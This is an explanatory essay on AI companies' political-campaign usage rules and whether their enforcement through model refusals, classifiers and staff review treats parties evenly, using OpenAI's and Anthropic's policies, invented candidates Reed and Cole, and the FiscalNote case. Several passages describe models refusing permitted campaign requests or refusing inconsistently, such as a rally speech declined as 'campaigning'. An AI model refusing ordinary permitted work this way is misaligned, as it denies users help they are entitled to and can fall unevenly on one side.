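# Enforcing AI companies' political usage rules evenly across parties and campaigns

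## What the campaign rules are and what even enforcement means

An AI company's usage policy sets out what people may use its products for, and some usage policies restrict election campaigning. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, prohibits scaled messaging in a help page for users, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. Nobody may use its products to produce or send campaign messages in bulk, or in many tailored versions, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a narrower rule. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits deceptive campaign messages, while its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists writing campaign content as a legitimate request. Each company enforces its own rule through models that decline requests, software that looks for violations and staff who can close accounts. Enforcement is even, roughly, when a campaign's party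 makes no difference to any of these steps. That rough definition covers at least three different standards, and a company can meet one while failing another.

American law leaves many of the rules on campaigns' use of AI to the companies. According to the legal alert *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), no federal law yet regulates political ads that use deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people), though more than 30 states had passed some kind of law by June 2026. The Federal Election Commission rejected a 2023 petition to ban AI misrepresentation of candidates in ads, a decision its then chairman defended in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*. These efforts concern faked voices and likenesses. Whether a campaign may have a chatbot write its fundraising emails is mostly up to the chatbot's maker, which can change its rules. Anthropic (2024) barred campaigns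 from using Claude to solicit votes or contributions.

### Who the campaigns are and how they reach a model

Candidates for federal office and political parties raise and spend money through committees. Political action committees (PACs) pool donors' money to support or oppose candidates, and super PACs may raise unlimited sums as long as they give none of it directly to candidates. Consultants write much of the copy for all of these groups. Much of the online giving goes through two fundraising platforms, WinRed for Republicans and ActBlue for Democrats. Since each platform serves one side, a penalty against either would fall almost entirely on one party, even if the reason for it were neutral.

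Campaigns already pay for AI tools. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post analysis of campaign finance filings, in which 39 congressional candidates and around 30 PACs and parties reported payments to OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, at roughly $9,700. These sums are small, but consultants told the Post that the filings understate real use. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57% of respondents reported using AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. These figures don't show how often campaigns broke the rules, because OpenAI permits many kinds of campaign use, meaning any use of an AI product to help or oppose a candidate, party or ballot measure. Permitted uses include internal memos, research summaries and speeches that a person will deliver. But two candidates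 stated in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising.

A campaign can reach a model in several ways:

- A staff member types into the consumer app, perhaps on a personal account.
- The campaign or its consulting firm buys a business account.
- A programmer connects the campaign's own software to the model through the developer interface, or API.
- The campaign buys a vendor's product that has the model inside it, and may not know whose model it is.
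- Any of these developers may rent the model through a cloud provider instead of from its maker.

Anthropic applies its policy to all of these routes, but the route affects who checks for violations. When customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, for example, Microsoft's own authorized employees assess flagged content. The route also affects how many campaigns a penalty affects, because closing a vendor's account cuts off every campaign it serves.

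Early cases involved products built on a model. Semafor reported that in 2023 OpenAI intervened over how the Washington company FiscalNote described VoterVoice, a product that helps interest groups send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. OpenAI did not object to a related product that coached advocacy groups on their emails. According to *OpenAI Shuts Down ChatGPT Use in Bot Supporting Dean Phillips* (Yen, 2024), OpenAI first acted against the use of its technology in a political campaign in January 2024. Phillips was then challenging Joe Biden, a fellow Democrat, for their party's presidential nomination.

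### The chain of enforcement

Enforcement starts with a rule, from which the company may exempt someone. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), specific partners can get case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions. The model may decline a request, which is called a refusal. A refusal need not affect the account, and Anthropic tells users that a block is not in itself a sign of a violation. The company also tries to detect violations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes classifiers (automated systems that label a request, conversation or account as a likely violation), user reports, and staff who may review what the systems flag. If the company concludes that someone broke the rule, it can take an enforcement action (a warning, limit, suspension or ban). For individual users, OpenAI typically warns or blocks the reply, and bans only for egregious behavior. The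 user can appeal, and OpenAI reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. The company may also report on its enforcement, as OpenAI has done in Europe with a document that covers account terminations.

Party could affect each of these steps in a different way. A company might write a rule that singles out a technique one party happens to rely on. A few people decide who gets an exemption, and the other side may never learn that one was granted. A model might refuse more often when a request names one party's candidate, because of a pattern it learned in training. A classifier could have learned one party's slogans better than the other's. Organized rivals can file user reports and have an obvious motive to do so.

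Penalties can also become uneven because OpenAI takes past and repeat violations into account. If detection catches one party's campaigns more often early on, those campaigns will face heavier penalties later for the same act. A campaign with lawyers and a contact at the company will probably also do better on appeal than one that writes to the support address. A report with no breakdown by party will hide any unevenness.

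### False positives, false negatives and base rates

Some of the unevenness will come from plain mistakes. A false positive is a permitted use that the company treats as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. Whether a decision is a mistake depends on the company's rule. If a model refuses to write 50 versions of an honest fundraising text, the refusal is correct under OpenAI's policy but would be a false positive under Anthropic's.

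How much the mistakes matter depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations or accounts that actually break the rule. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that the company analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found requests that violated its election rules in about 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000. That is about five conversations, so the estimate is rough.

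At such a low base rate, most of the flags raised by even a very good classifier are wrong. Suppose (these error rates are invented) that a classifier catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of permitted conversations. A million conversations would contain about 20 violations, and the classifier would flag nearly all of them, along with about 1,000 conversations that broke no rule. Around 98% of its flags would be false positives.

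Human review should clear many of these before anyone loses an account, but an automated block takes effect before a person has looked. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for penalties when the company learned of a violation, while the version in force since November 12, 2026 provides for them when it suspects one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, picked out this change as important for every customer. The lower standard of proof will tend to catch more violators and more innocent users. If those innocent users lean toward one party, wrongful penalties will fall more heavily on that party's supporters.

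The 0.002% figure shouldn't be applied to other settings. OpenAI prohibits more, so more of its users' activity will count as violations. The violation rate is surely far higher among campaign accounts than among the general public. It may also change with the election calendar. Conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations in Anthropic's October analysis and more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

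### Three meanings of even enforcement

Even enforcement can mean any of the following:

- **Neutral rule:** the rule neither names nor favors a party.
- **Equal treatment:** the same conduct gets the same response, whichever party it serves.
- **Equal burden:** the rule and its enforcement cost each party's users about as much.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Reed, a Republican, and Cole, a Democrat, are running for the same House seat. On the same afternoon, each campaign asks ChatGPT for 50 versions of the same fundraising text, one for each segment of its donor list. The requests differ only in the candidate's name and party. OpenAI's rule is neutral because it prohibits both requests and doesn't mention any party.

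Now suppose ChatGPT reliably writes the texts for Reed but declines to write them for Cole, because of their parties. The rule is still neutral, but ChatGPT isn't treating Reed and Cole equally.

Suppose instead that ChatGPT treats the two campaigns identically, and look at the parties as a whole. Say each party has 100 campaigns, and 60 of the Democratic ones use ChatGPT for bulk texts against 20 of the Republican ones. OpenAI catches half of the violators on each side and suspends them. Every violator ran the same risk, so treatment is equal. But 30 Democratic campaigns lose their accounts and only 10 Republican ones do, so the burden is three times as heavy on one side. (The numbers could as easily run the other way.)

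OpenAI could equalize the number of suspensions by suspending 20 campaigns from each party. Then a Democratic violator would have a one in three chance of suspension, while a Republican violator would certainly be suspended. Whenever one party's campaigns break a rule more often, a company that enforces it with equal rigor will penalize that party more. The company can equalize the penalties only by treating the same conduct differently.

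The rule can also be the only thing at fault. If the policy exempted texts sent through ActBlue but not those sent through WinRed, its wording would favor one party. But if nobody ever used the exemption, treatment and burden would be the same as without it.

A neutral rule is the easiest of the three to check, since anyone can read the policy, but it guarantees the least. Equal treatment is closest to what most people mean by fairness, but someone has to decide what counts as the same conduct. Reed's and Cole's texts have identical wording, but if one goes to 500 people and the other to 500,000, a company concerned about scale could reasonably respond differently.

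Equal burden is the most contested meaning of even enforcement. The argument for it is that a company could hurt one party without naming it by banning whatever that party does most. The argument against it is that a party whose campaigns break a reasonable rule more often has no grounds for complaint when they incur more penalties. Both arguments seem right as far as they go, which suggests treating unequal burden as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. Differences in the parties' conduct may explain why one incurs more penalties for actual violations, but they don't excuse more false positives, because the people wrongly penalized did nothing the rule forbids.

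### Inconsistency, disparate treatment and disparate impact

Three kinds of failure are easy to confuse when a campaign complains. Inconsistent enforcement means the same conduct gets different treatment on different occasions, regardless of which party it serves. Partisan disparate treatment means the same conduct gets different treatment because of the party it serves. Partisan disparate impact means a rule that doesn't mention party burdens one party's users more than another's. The last two terms come from American discrimination law, where disparate treatment generally involves intent. With an AI model, the cause may instead be a learned pattern that nobody at the company wanted or knew about, but the harm to the campaign is the same.

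In the Post's tests, reporters asked ChatGPT for an email soliciting donations for a specific candidate. ChatGPT sometimes wrote it, but declined the same prompt later the same day. Because the candidate was the same, the candidate's party can't explain the inconsistency.

Inconsistency can look like partisanship, though. If ChatGPT declined such requests at random half the time, and Reed and Cole each asked once, they would get different answers half the time. A quarter of the time, only Cole would be refused, and Cole could publish screenshots of the two answers that seemed to show bias. To tell chance from partisanship, a tester would have to repeat the request many times with both parties' names.

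Random enforcement can also be uneven in its effects. A consultant who knows that refusals are erratic will ask again, while a first-time volunteer may give up. If one party has more of the experienced staff, the model will in effect enforce the ban more strictly against the other side, even if its refusals don't depend on party.

### Political bias in ordinary answers

Political bias in a model's answers is a different subject from the enforcement of a usage policy. It concerns whether a member of the public who asks about tariffs or abortion gets an accurate answer, and whether the model puts more effort into one side's case than the other's. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) covers the ban on scaled messaging separately from the company's evaluation of political bias.

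Anthropic also measures them with separate tests. One scores how impartially a model engages with prompts from across the political spectrum; Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The other checks whether a model follows the election rules, using 300 harmful requests it should decline and 300 legitimate ones it should fulfill. Opus 4.7 scored 100% on that test and Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%. Neither test shows whether enforcement is even across parties, because the first doesn't cover the rules and the second gives one score for all 600 prompts. A model that wrongly declined six legitimate requests, all for the same party's candidates, would still score 99%.

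A refusal can fall near the line between uneven enforcement and bias. Suppose volunteers for Reed and Cole each ask ChatGPT to draft a speech they will deliver at a rally, which OpenAI permits. If the model writes Reed's speech but refuses Cole's on the ground that it can't help with campaigning, the refusal is an enforcement failure. It is a false positive, and also disparate treatment if party is the reason. If the model writes both speeches but Cole's is noticeably weaker, the problem is bias, because no rule was enforced.

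## Writing the rule: what campaigns may not do

A company that wants to restrict campaigns can prohibit all campaign use, or only bulk messages, messages tailored to particular voters, or deceptive messages. It can also exclude certain users, such as registered campaigns. All of these rules can pass as neutral because none of them names a party, but they differ in how much they leave to the enforcer's judgment and in which campaigns they hurt most.

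### Five kinds of restriction

A ban by purpose covers anything meant to help or oppose a candidate, party or ballot measure. To apply it, the enforcer has to work out what each request is for. A teacher preparing a class debate and a campaign volunteer can ask for the same defense of a candidate's tax plan, and the model can usually judge their purpose only from their words. Its guesses could favor a party if one side's activity looks less political. For example, a church's voter guide might pass as religious material while a union's counts as campaigning, or the reverse, depending on who labels them.

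A ban on bulk messages should need less judgment to enforce, because an enforcer can count messages. But the rule must set a numerical limit and say whether it applies to versions of a message or to recipients. Whatever the limit, the ban will burden the party that depends more on small donations raised by email and text. It will also burden campaigns that can't afford writers, since a rich campaign can still pay people to write 50 versions.

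A rule against targeted political messages has to specify how narrow an audience is too narrow, because nearly every political message is written for some audience. It might prohibit messages for a demographic group, or only messages based on data about individuals. A targeting ban hurts a party more if its supporters live scattered among opponents, because it has to find them one by one, while a party whose supporters live close together can reach them through local radio and billboards.

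A ban on deception requires reviewers to judge both whether accounts are fake and whether claims are misleading. An investigator can often settle the first question with facts, but campaigns routinely dispute the second, such as whether an ad misleads voters about an opponent's health plan. Reviewers who share one side's assumptions will find the other side's claims misleading more often. But one party's campaigns may in fact make more false claims, and someone who sees only the penalties can't tell whether a gap between the parties comes from the reviewers' bias or the campaigns' conduct.

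A ban on registered campaigns as users is the easiest rule to apply, because federal campaigns register with the Federal Election Commission and the list is public. But it is easy to evade, since a consultant, a volunteer or a friendly nonprofit can make the same request. The ban will also restrict a party that works mainly through its candidates and committees more than one that relies on outside groups.

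If even enforcement were the only goal, counts and lists of users would be the best basis for a rule, because they leave little room for party to influence enforcement. They may still be the wrong choice for a company that mainly fears deception.

A company can avoid some of this drafting by approving each use in advance. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, the AI company Cohere requires developers to describe their use and get approval. Prior approval is probably applied less evenly than a vague rule, since the staff will often know which side the applicant works for.

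### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI has tried most of these approaches. It banned political campaigns from using ChatGPT when it released the chatbot in 2022, according to a Washington Post article, *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads* (2023). In March 2023, it narrowed the ban to the uses it considered riskiest. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* lists these as producing large volumes of campaign materials, aiming them at specific demographics, and building campaign chatbots.

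The rule became broader again in 2024. The new clause, which the Mozilla Foundation quoted, prohibited political campaigning and lobbying in general, and gave materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics" as an example. OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion, and would not let people build campaign applications until it knew more.

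By November 2025 the rule had shrunk to the words "political campaigning" in a list of prohibited uses that also included lobbying, election interference and demobilization (discouraging people from voting). The usage policy that took effect on November 20, 2026 keeps that wording, which looks like a complete ban when read alone.

OpenAI's help article on campaigning makes the rule much narrower, because it defines campaigning as scaled messaging, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. Besides creating such messages, nobody may:

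- automate a campaign's outreach
- decide which individuals should receive which message
- run a public-facing campaign chatbot
- connect campaign messages to another company's distribution tools

These limits apply to every user, including people with no formal tie to a campaign. A campaign that tailors messages to individuals or segments breaks the rule even if a person reads the messages before they go out. Otherwise, a campaign could get around the rule by having staff approve thousands of messages with little scrutiny. However, this means OpenAI also prohibits tailored messages that are accurate and carefully checked.

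The article gives no number for "scaled". It suggests that campaigns consider whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messages or automates their distribution, but this repeats the undefined word. Its examples include campaign emails and posts, also with no mention of quantity. OpenAI permits speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. A phone script that 200 volunteers read to 40,000 voters therefore seems to be allowed, while the same words in an email to 400 supporters may not be.

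Data analysis raises a similar problem. Campaigns may analyze data to find trends, but may not work out which voter should get which message. For example, a campaign may find that parents in one county care most about school closures, but may not use that finding to decide who gets an email about schools. OpenAI's usage policy separately prohibits classifying individuals by their personal traits or social behavior, so a campaign that has the model score each voter's likely support could break both rules.

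OpenAI could fix much of this by stating a threshold, say ten versions or 1,000 recipients. Some campaigns would split the work among volunteers to stay below it, but the company could look for this, and two reviewers of the same account would at least apply the same test.

Keeping the definition in a help article also makes the rule's history hard to check. The usage policy has a changelog with 14 entries going back to February 2021. None mentions campaigning, and there is no entry for March 2023, when, according to the Post, OpenAI narrowed the ban. The help article has no changelog, only a note of how long ago OpenAI last updated it. OpenAI could change the definition in the middle of a race, and a campaign that lost its account might struggle to show what the rule had been the week before.

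### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic also began with a broad ban, which it has since narrowed twice. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes a May 2024 policy revision that prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. The revision took effect in June, five months before the presidential election.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, from August 2025, explains why the company gave up the broad ban. Anthropic had thought the ban appropriate because the effects of AI-generated content on democratic processes were unknown, and it still took those risks seriously. But users had reported that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Banning a purpose tends to have this effect because a policy brief and a campaign document can be nearly identical. The replacement, in force from September 15, 2025, prohibited deceptive and disruptive uses, as well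 as "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

The version that took effect on November 12, 2026 drops the targeting clause, as Rijo pointed out. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that version's changes as clarifications of existing rules. Dropping the clause was more than a clarification, because the policy no longer specifically bans campaigns from matching honest messages to voter profiles. Anthropic may have been giving the clause less weight for some time, since its April 2026 summary of its election rules left out targeting while the ban was still in force.

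The policy's new emphasis is on deception. Anthropic had caught propaganda offices, state-run media and private companies using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Its rules against this were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and it gathered them into one section that covers both commercial and political deception. That list of offenders doesn't include candidates or parties, so the change seems to respond more to covert influence operations than to ordinary campaigns.

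Anthropic's current policy prohibits campaigns from inventing supporters, hiding who paid for a message, faking statements by real candidates, and using deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. It also prohibits false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies or voting procedures. It allows public campaign chatbots, which OpenAI prohibits altogether, if they disclose that they are AI. Anthropic adds that its prohibitions don't categorically exclude any industry or line of business, which amounts to rejecting bans based on who the user is.

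Two parts of this policy give the enforcer a lot of discretion. One covers automated messages sent to voters at scale, which break the rule only if they "conceal their artificial origin". Suppose Claude writes a fundraising text, software sends it to 100,000 people under the candidate's name, and the text doesn't mention AI. If not mentioning AI counts as concealment, Anthropic prohibits much of the automated texting that OpenAI prohibits. If a message conceals its origin only when it claims to come from a human, the clause covers very little of what campaigns do.

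The ban on misleading information about candidates and policies is even more open to interpretation. An enforcer could apply it to many attack ads in a close race, and it doesn't require that the campaign meant to mislead. A company that wants to enforce the ban evenly could limit it to false statements about checkable facts, such as a polling date or a recorded vote. It would then miss some deception, but its reviewers would spend less time judging arguments between the parties.

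Some targeting may also remain prohibited under other headings. Anthropic doesn't allow customers to score people on their social behavior without notifying them or getting their consent. Campaigns commonly score voters on how likely they are to turn out. The policy doesn't specify whether voting counts as social behavior, so someone at Anthropic would have to decide.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has a purpose ban like the one Anthropic abandoned. As ConductAtlas quotes it, users may not generate images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election's outcome. The table compares the rules.

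| Rule | Turns on | What campaigns may not do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | User | Use ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Scale, targeting | Produce materials in high volumes, aim them at demographic groups, build campaign chatbots |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Purpose | Campaign or lobby, including with personalized materials |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Scale, targeting | Create or send messages in bulk, choose who gets which message, run public chatbots |
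| Anthropic, June 2024 | Purpose | Campaign or lobby |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Deception, targeting | Deceive voters, disrupt elections, match messages to individual profiles |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Deception | Deceive voters, hide who is speaking, disrupt elections |
| Midjourney | Purpose | Make images for campaigns or to influence an election |

### Four hard cases

These rules clearly allow or forbid most requests. The following four are harder to judge, and all come from supporters of Reed, the invented Republican House candidate.

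A staff member requests one email asking supporters for $25. Anthropic's policy allows this as long as the email is honest. Under OpenAI's policy, the answer depends on what "scaled" describes. If it describes the number of versions, one email is permitted. If it describes the audience, an email to Reed's whole list is prohibited, but a note to one donor is permitted. OpenAI's text supports both readings, so a model will probably not apply the same one every time.

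OpenAI clearly prohibits making 50 versions of the email, even if Reed's staff read them all. Anthropic allows it now, but before November 12 the answer depended on how the campaign made the versions. Fifty subject lines for a test would have been acceptable, while versions built from each donor's giving history would have been personalized targeting. Versions for 50 broad segments of the list were a less clear case, because the clause covered "individual profiles or data" without specifying what kind of data.

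A conservative group that backs Reed wants its guide comparing the candidates translated into Vietnamese. OpenAI permits accessibility work, and a guide that contained only polling places and deadlines would not advocate for anyone. But a partisan group picked the issues in this guide, so it could amount to implied advocacy even if every line is true. OpenAI's test covers adapting scaled messages as well as creating them, so translating the guide for mass distribution could be a violation.

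Anthropic would instead check whether the guide is accurate and whether the group hides its sponsorship. A mistranslated registration deadline could break Anthropic's rule on voting information even if the error was unintentional. Under both policies, the party with more supporters who need translations faces more of the risk.

Reed's campaign uses the model to help draft a housing plan, then asks for a social media post promoting it. Anthropic allows both, if the post is honest. OpenAI's definition of campaigning doesn't cover drafting the plan, because a plan is not a message to voters. The post is a harder case because it promotes the plan without mentioning the election, but it implicitly advocates for Reed, and OpenAI includes posts among its examples of prohibited content. OpenAI would permit the same paragraph if Reed read it aloud at a rally.

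If the post instead promoted a bill already before Congress, it might not be campaigning. OpenAI also prohibits lobbying, but its help article defines only campaigning.

Anthropic's approach gives clearer answers in these four cases, mainly because all four involve honest messages. OpenAI's would be clearer for a misleading attack ad, because OpenAI could refuse to produce it in bulk without deciding whether it was true, while Anthropic would have to judge the claim.

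### The case for and against a broad ban

The Republican strategist Eric Wilson has objected that the lines seem arbitrary, and the housing post and the phone script support his objection. OpenAI answers such criticism by saying that its limits should give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". That is a reason to have limits, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI draws the line between a script and an email.

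Any rule about scale will look arbitrary near the threshold, just as a speed limit does. That isn't unfair to either party if everyone can see where the threshold is. An unclear threshold is a bigger problem for evenhanded enforcement than an arbitrary one, because the enforcer has to decide where it lies, and party affiliation can influence that decision.

OpenAI's reason also provides no clear point for ending the ban. In 2024 the company was waiting to learn how well its tools could persuade people, which researchers can measure, but nobody has a test for whether the public has adapted. A temporary ban should come with a condition for lifting it, or at least a review date. Otherwise it's hard to judge whether the ban has served its purpose.

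Researchers have since produced some of the evidence OpenAI was waiting for. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is fairly strong support for caution about campaign use, since campaigns mostly persuade people and raise money.

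Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested a slower, more hidden kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

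The size of that second effect is a problem for a rule aimed only at deception. Anthropic's policy would allow a campaign to run an openly persuasive chatbot, as long as the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI and kept to the truth. The experiments seem to support OpenAI's ban on public campaign chatbots more than any other part of its rule. They give much less support to its ban on bulk writing, because a conversation that answers a voter's doubts is very different from 50 versions of an email that most people will delete.

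Effects may be smaller in a real race, because views on an economic policy are probably easier to move than a partisan's choice of candidate. A campaign also has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and the opposing campaign can build one too. And effective persuasion isn't a harm in itself. If accurate arguments change voters' minds, it's not obvious that a company should prevent it.

The strongest arguments against a broad ban are practical. A ban blocks legitimate work, as Anthropic's users reported. It also does little to keep AI-written messages from voters when a campaign that can't use ChatGPT for bulk email can switch to Claude and stay within the rules. And if the company doesn't enforce the ban, it puts the campaigns that obey at a disadvantage. The Post found ChatGPT writing targeted messages months after the 2023 rule took effect.

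Anthropic's report after the midterms that misuse had remained rare is weak evidence for a narrow rule. A narrower rule counts fewer things as misuse, so a low rate of violations can't show whether the permitted bulk messages did any harm.

On the current evidence, a ban on campaign chatbots seems easier to justify than a ban on using AI to write emails. The persuasion results that favor a chatbot ban are also a reason to worry about uneven enforcement. If an AI fundraiser brings in nearly three times what a canvasser does, a ban that binds only one party's campaigns is worth a great deal of money to the other party.

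### Changing the rule near an election

A rule change most affects the campaigns that already rely heavily on the tool. Suppose a company bans the use of its model to write bulk fundraising texts in mid-October. Reed's campaign employs four writers and is barely affected. Cole's campaign has two staff members who have written every text with the model since spring, so it has to rebuild its fundraising three weeks before the vote. If Cole's party has more campaigns like this than Reed's, the change hurts Cole's party more, even if the rule is worded neutrally.

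Loosening a rule late in an election can also affect campaigns unevenly, because a campaign with a good voter file and a programmer can use the new freedom within days, while one without them may not manage it before Election Day.

According to its changelog, OpenAI revised its usage policy on January 10, 2024, five days before the Iowa caucuses opened the presidential contest. A consultant who used ChatGPT for single, untargeted campaign ads could have complied with the March 2023 rules and then broken the broader 2024 rule by doing the same work. The change is less of an excuse for the chatbot supporting Dean Phillips, because the 2023 rules already prohibited campaign chatbots.

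Anthropic published its latest policy on October 8, 2026, but the policy took effect on November 12, nine days after the midterms. The targeting ban therefore stayed in place for the whole general election campaign, and nobody had to adjust in the final weeks. But any campaign penalized for targeting in late October would have lost access under a rule the company had already announced it would drop.

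Delaying rule changes until after the vote is a sensible default, but a company would still need to be able to act in emergencies, such as when a new way of faking a candidate's voice appears in the last week. For other changes, it could first check how many campaigns from each party use the feature it plans to restrict. If the change would mostly affect one party, the company could give campaigns more notice.

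## Exemptions and special terms

A company can change whom a rule affects by exempting some users or activities, even if the rule's main wording stays the same. Exemptions are often sensible, since a ban on all campaign use would stop a treasurer from getting help with a compliance form. But each exemption helps the campaigns that use it, and if those campaigns are mostly in one party, a neutrally worded rule will affect the parties unevenly.

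### The main kinds of exemption

Campaigns may generally use models for internal work such as memos and data analysis. This exemption is most useful to campaigns with a large voter file and people to analyze it, so it gives one party an advantage if its campaigns have more money or share better data. Its limits are also hard to enforce. OpenAI can see someone drafting a memo, but not whether a staff member later pastes the text into an email to supporters, so the exemption favors campaigns willing to misdescribe their work.

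OpenAI's exemption for words that a person will speak favors a party with many volunteers to make calls and knock on doors, and does little for a party that reaches its voters mainly by text.

Nonpartisan voter information is the safest exemption when the company supplies the information itself. For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI built registration deadlines and voting locations from the organization Democracy Works into ChatGPT, and Anthropic planned a banner directing users to the same organization's TurboVote service. Any user who asks can get this help. Outside groups that want the exemption for their own messages are harder to judge. A neutrally worded registration drive can still help one party, depending on whether it goes to college students or rural churchgoers, and a reviewer who reads only the text will miss this.

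A rule that defines campaigning as support for a candidate, party or ballot measure doesn't cover issue advocacy. A gun owners' group or an abortion rights group can send bulk messages that its favored party's candidates can't, and the party with more such allies benefits. Anthropic's earlier broad ban avoided this problem because it also covered advocacy for any "issue or position".

A company can also approve exceptions for particular customers or products. When deciding whether to grant one, OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception covers only the approved partner and use. The one example in OpenAI's policy is national security and law enforcement work. The policy does not rule out an exception for campaigning, and OpenAI does not commit to publishing the exceptions it grants.

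Approving one vendor can affect many races. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a 2023 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that most political fundraising emails come from firms that each work for dozens of campaigns, and asked whether such a firm could use OpenAI's models. These firms tend to work for one party, so exempting one firm would exempt dozens of that party's campaigns.

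### FiscalNote and the grassroots exemption

OpenAI's 2023 dispute with FiscalNote, the Washington company behind the VoterVoice messaging platform, produced an exemption for "grassroots advocacy". That April, FiscalNote announced that it was bringing ChatGPT to "the multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". It named trade associations, political parties and nonprofits as VoterVoice customers. They used the platform to mobilize their members and to write to lawmakers about legislation, sending 371 million messages in 2022. The new feature, SmartCheck, assessed a draft email's length, links and wording, and had ChatGPT rewrite the subject line.

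OpenAI told FiscalNote that it couldn't advertise the use of ChatGPT for politics. According to Semafor, this was the first known case of OpenAI policing how a company advertised OpenAI's technology. OpenAI did not object to SmartCheck itself. FiscalNote said it had never intended to break the rules and had deleted the text to "ensure clarity".

FiscalNote (2023) replaced the release with one that referred only to the "advocacy industry", changed "political participation" to "grassroots participation", and dropped the list of customers, which had mentioned political parties. An editor's note limited SmartCheck to "grassroots advocacy campaigns only" and ruled out using it to write to elected or appointed officials. But FiscalNote was still rolling the feature out to more than a thousand customers, the same number as before, and didn't announce that any of them had lost access.

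"Grassroots" seems to have described what a customer was doing rather than who the customer was. A trade association could have ChatGPT improve an email urging 10,000 members to write to a senator, but not the letter to the senator. A political party could perhaps have qualified too, if it was rallying its members over a bill. Most people would not call either organization grassroots. On this reading, the exemption favors whichever party has more membership organizations on its side, however professional or well funded those organizations are.

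OpenAI had also recently chosen FiscalNote as one of its first "trusted partners" to supply legal and political data to ChatGPT users. There's no evidence that this influenced the outcome, but a rival vendor might have wondered whether it did, especially one that first learned of the exemption from a note at the bottom of FiscalNote's press release.

It is unclear whether the exemption was ever a general rule. Engadget described it as part of OpenAI's policy in August 2023, but used the same words as FiscalNote's note and may have taken them from it. OpenAI's current policy prohibits lobbying, with no exemption for grassroots groups, and OpenAI holds advocacy organizations to the same limits on campaign messages as everyone else. A group that wants to mobilize its members over a bill would have to argue that this isn't lobbying, or seek a case-by-case exception. FiscalNote (2026) still markets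 VoterVoice as a "leading grassroots advocacy platform", but that isn't evidence that OpenAI still exempts it.

### The incumbent problem

Suppose Cole, the invented Democratic candidate, already holds the House seat. Cole's congressional office has ChatGPT draft a newsletter telling 200,000 constituents about the money Cole won for a bridge. Reed's campaign asks ChatGPT for a letter to the same households about the money Reed would win for the next bridge. Neither the newsletter nor the letter includes a request for votes.

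Reed's letter is a bulk message promoting a candidate, so OpenAI's rule prohibits it. Cole's newsletter looks like official business, so a model or a reviewer will probably allow it, though it may help Cole's chances as much as the letter would help Reed's. OpenAI could treat the newsletter as implied advocacy, but its help article on campaigning doesn't mention office-holders. Unless OpenAI treats it that way, Cole can send AI-written mail to the whole district and Reed can't.

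Across many races, this advantage favors whichever party holds more seats. If one party holds 60 of a legislature's 100 seats and every member runs again against an opponent from the other party, the larger party's candidate has the advantage in 60 races and the smaller party's in 40. If the seats were split evenly, the advantages would cancel out across the chamber, though each race would still be uneven. The total can also mislead, because a newsletter is most likely to matter in close races, and the larger party might hold nine of the ten closest seats.

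The company treats all office-holders alike here, so this is partisan disparate impact, not disparate treatment. The advantage also passes to the other party when that party wins the seats. However, it helps whichever party is ahead stay ahead, which makes it more worrying than an advantage that falls at random.

Governments may also get better terms. OpenAI Academy's *OpenAI OneGov 2.0* (2026) describes a 27-month agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. From October 1, 2026, eligible federal, state, local and tribal governments could use ChatGPT without the usual monthly license fee of $15 per user and get 50% off eligible usage costs. If legislators' offices are eligible, Cole's staff could draft the newsletter at a discount that Reed's campaign can't get. A mayor running for re-election could benefit in the same way.

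Anthropic can also relax its rules for government customers. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out* quotes a clause that lets the company tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The clause doesn't rule out a contract that covers an elected official's mail to voters. But Anthropic's usual rule gives incumbents less of an advantage, because challengers may also send honest bulk mail.

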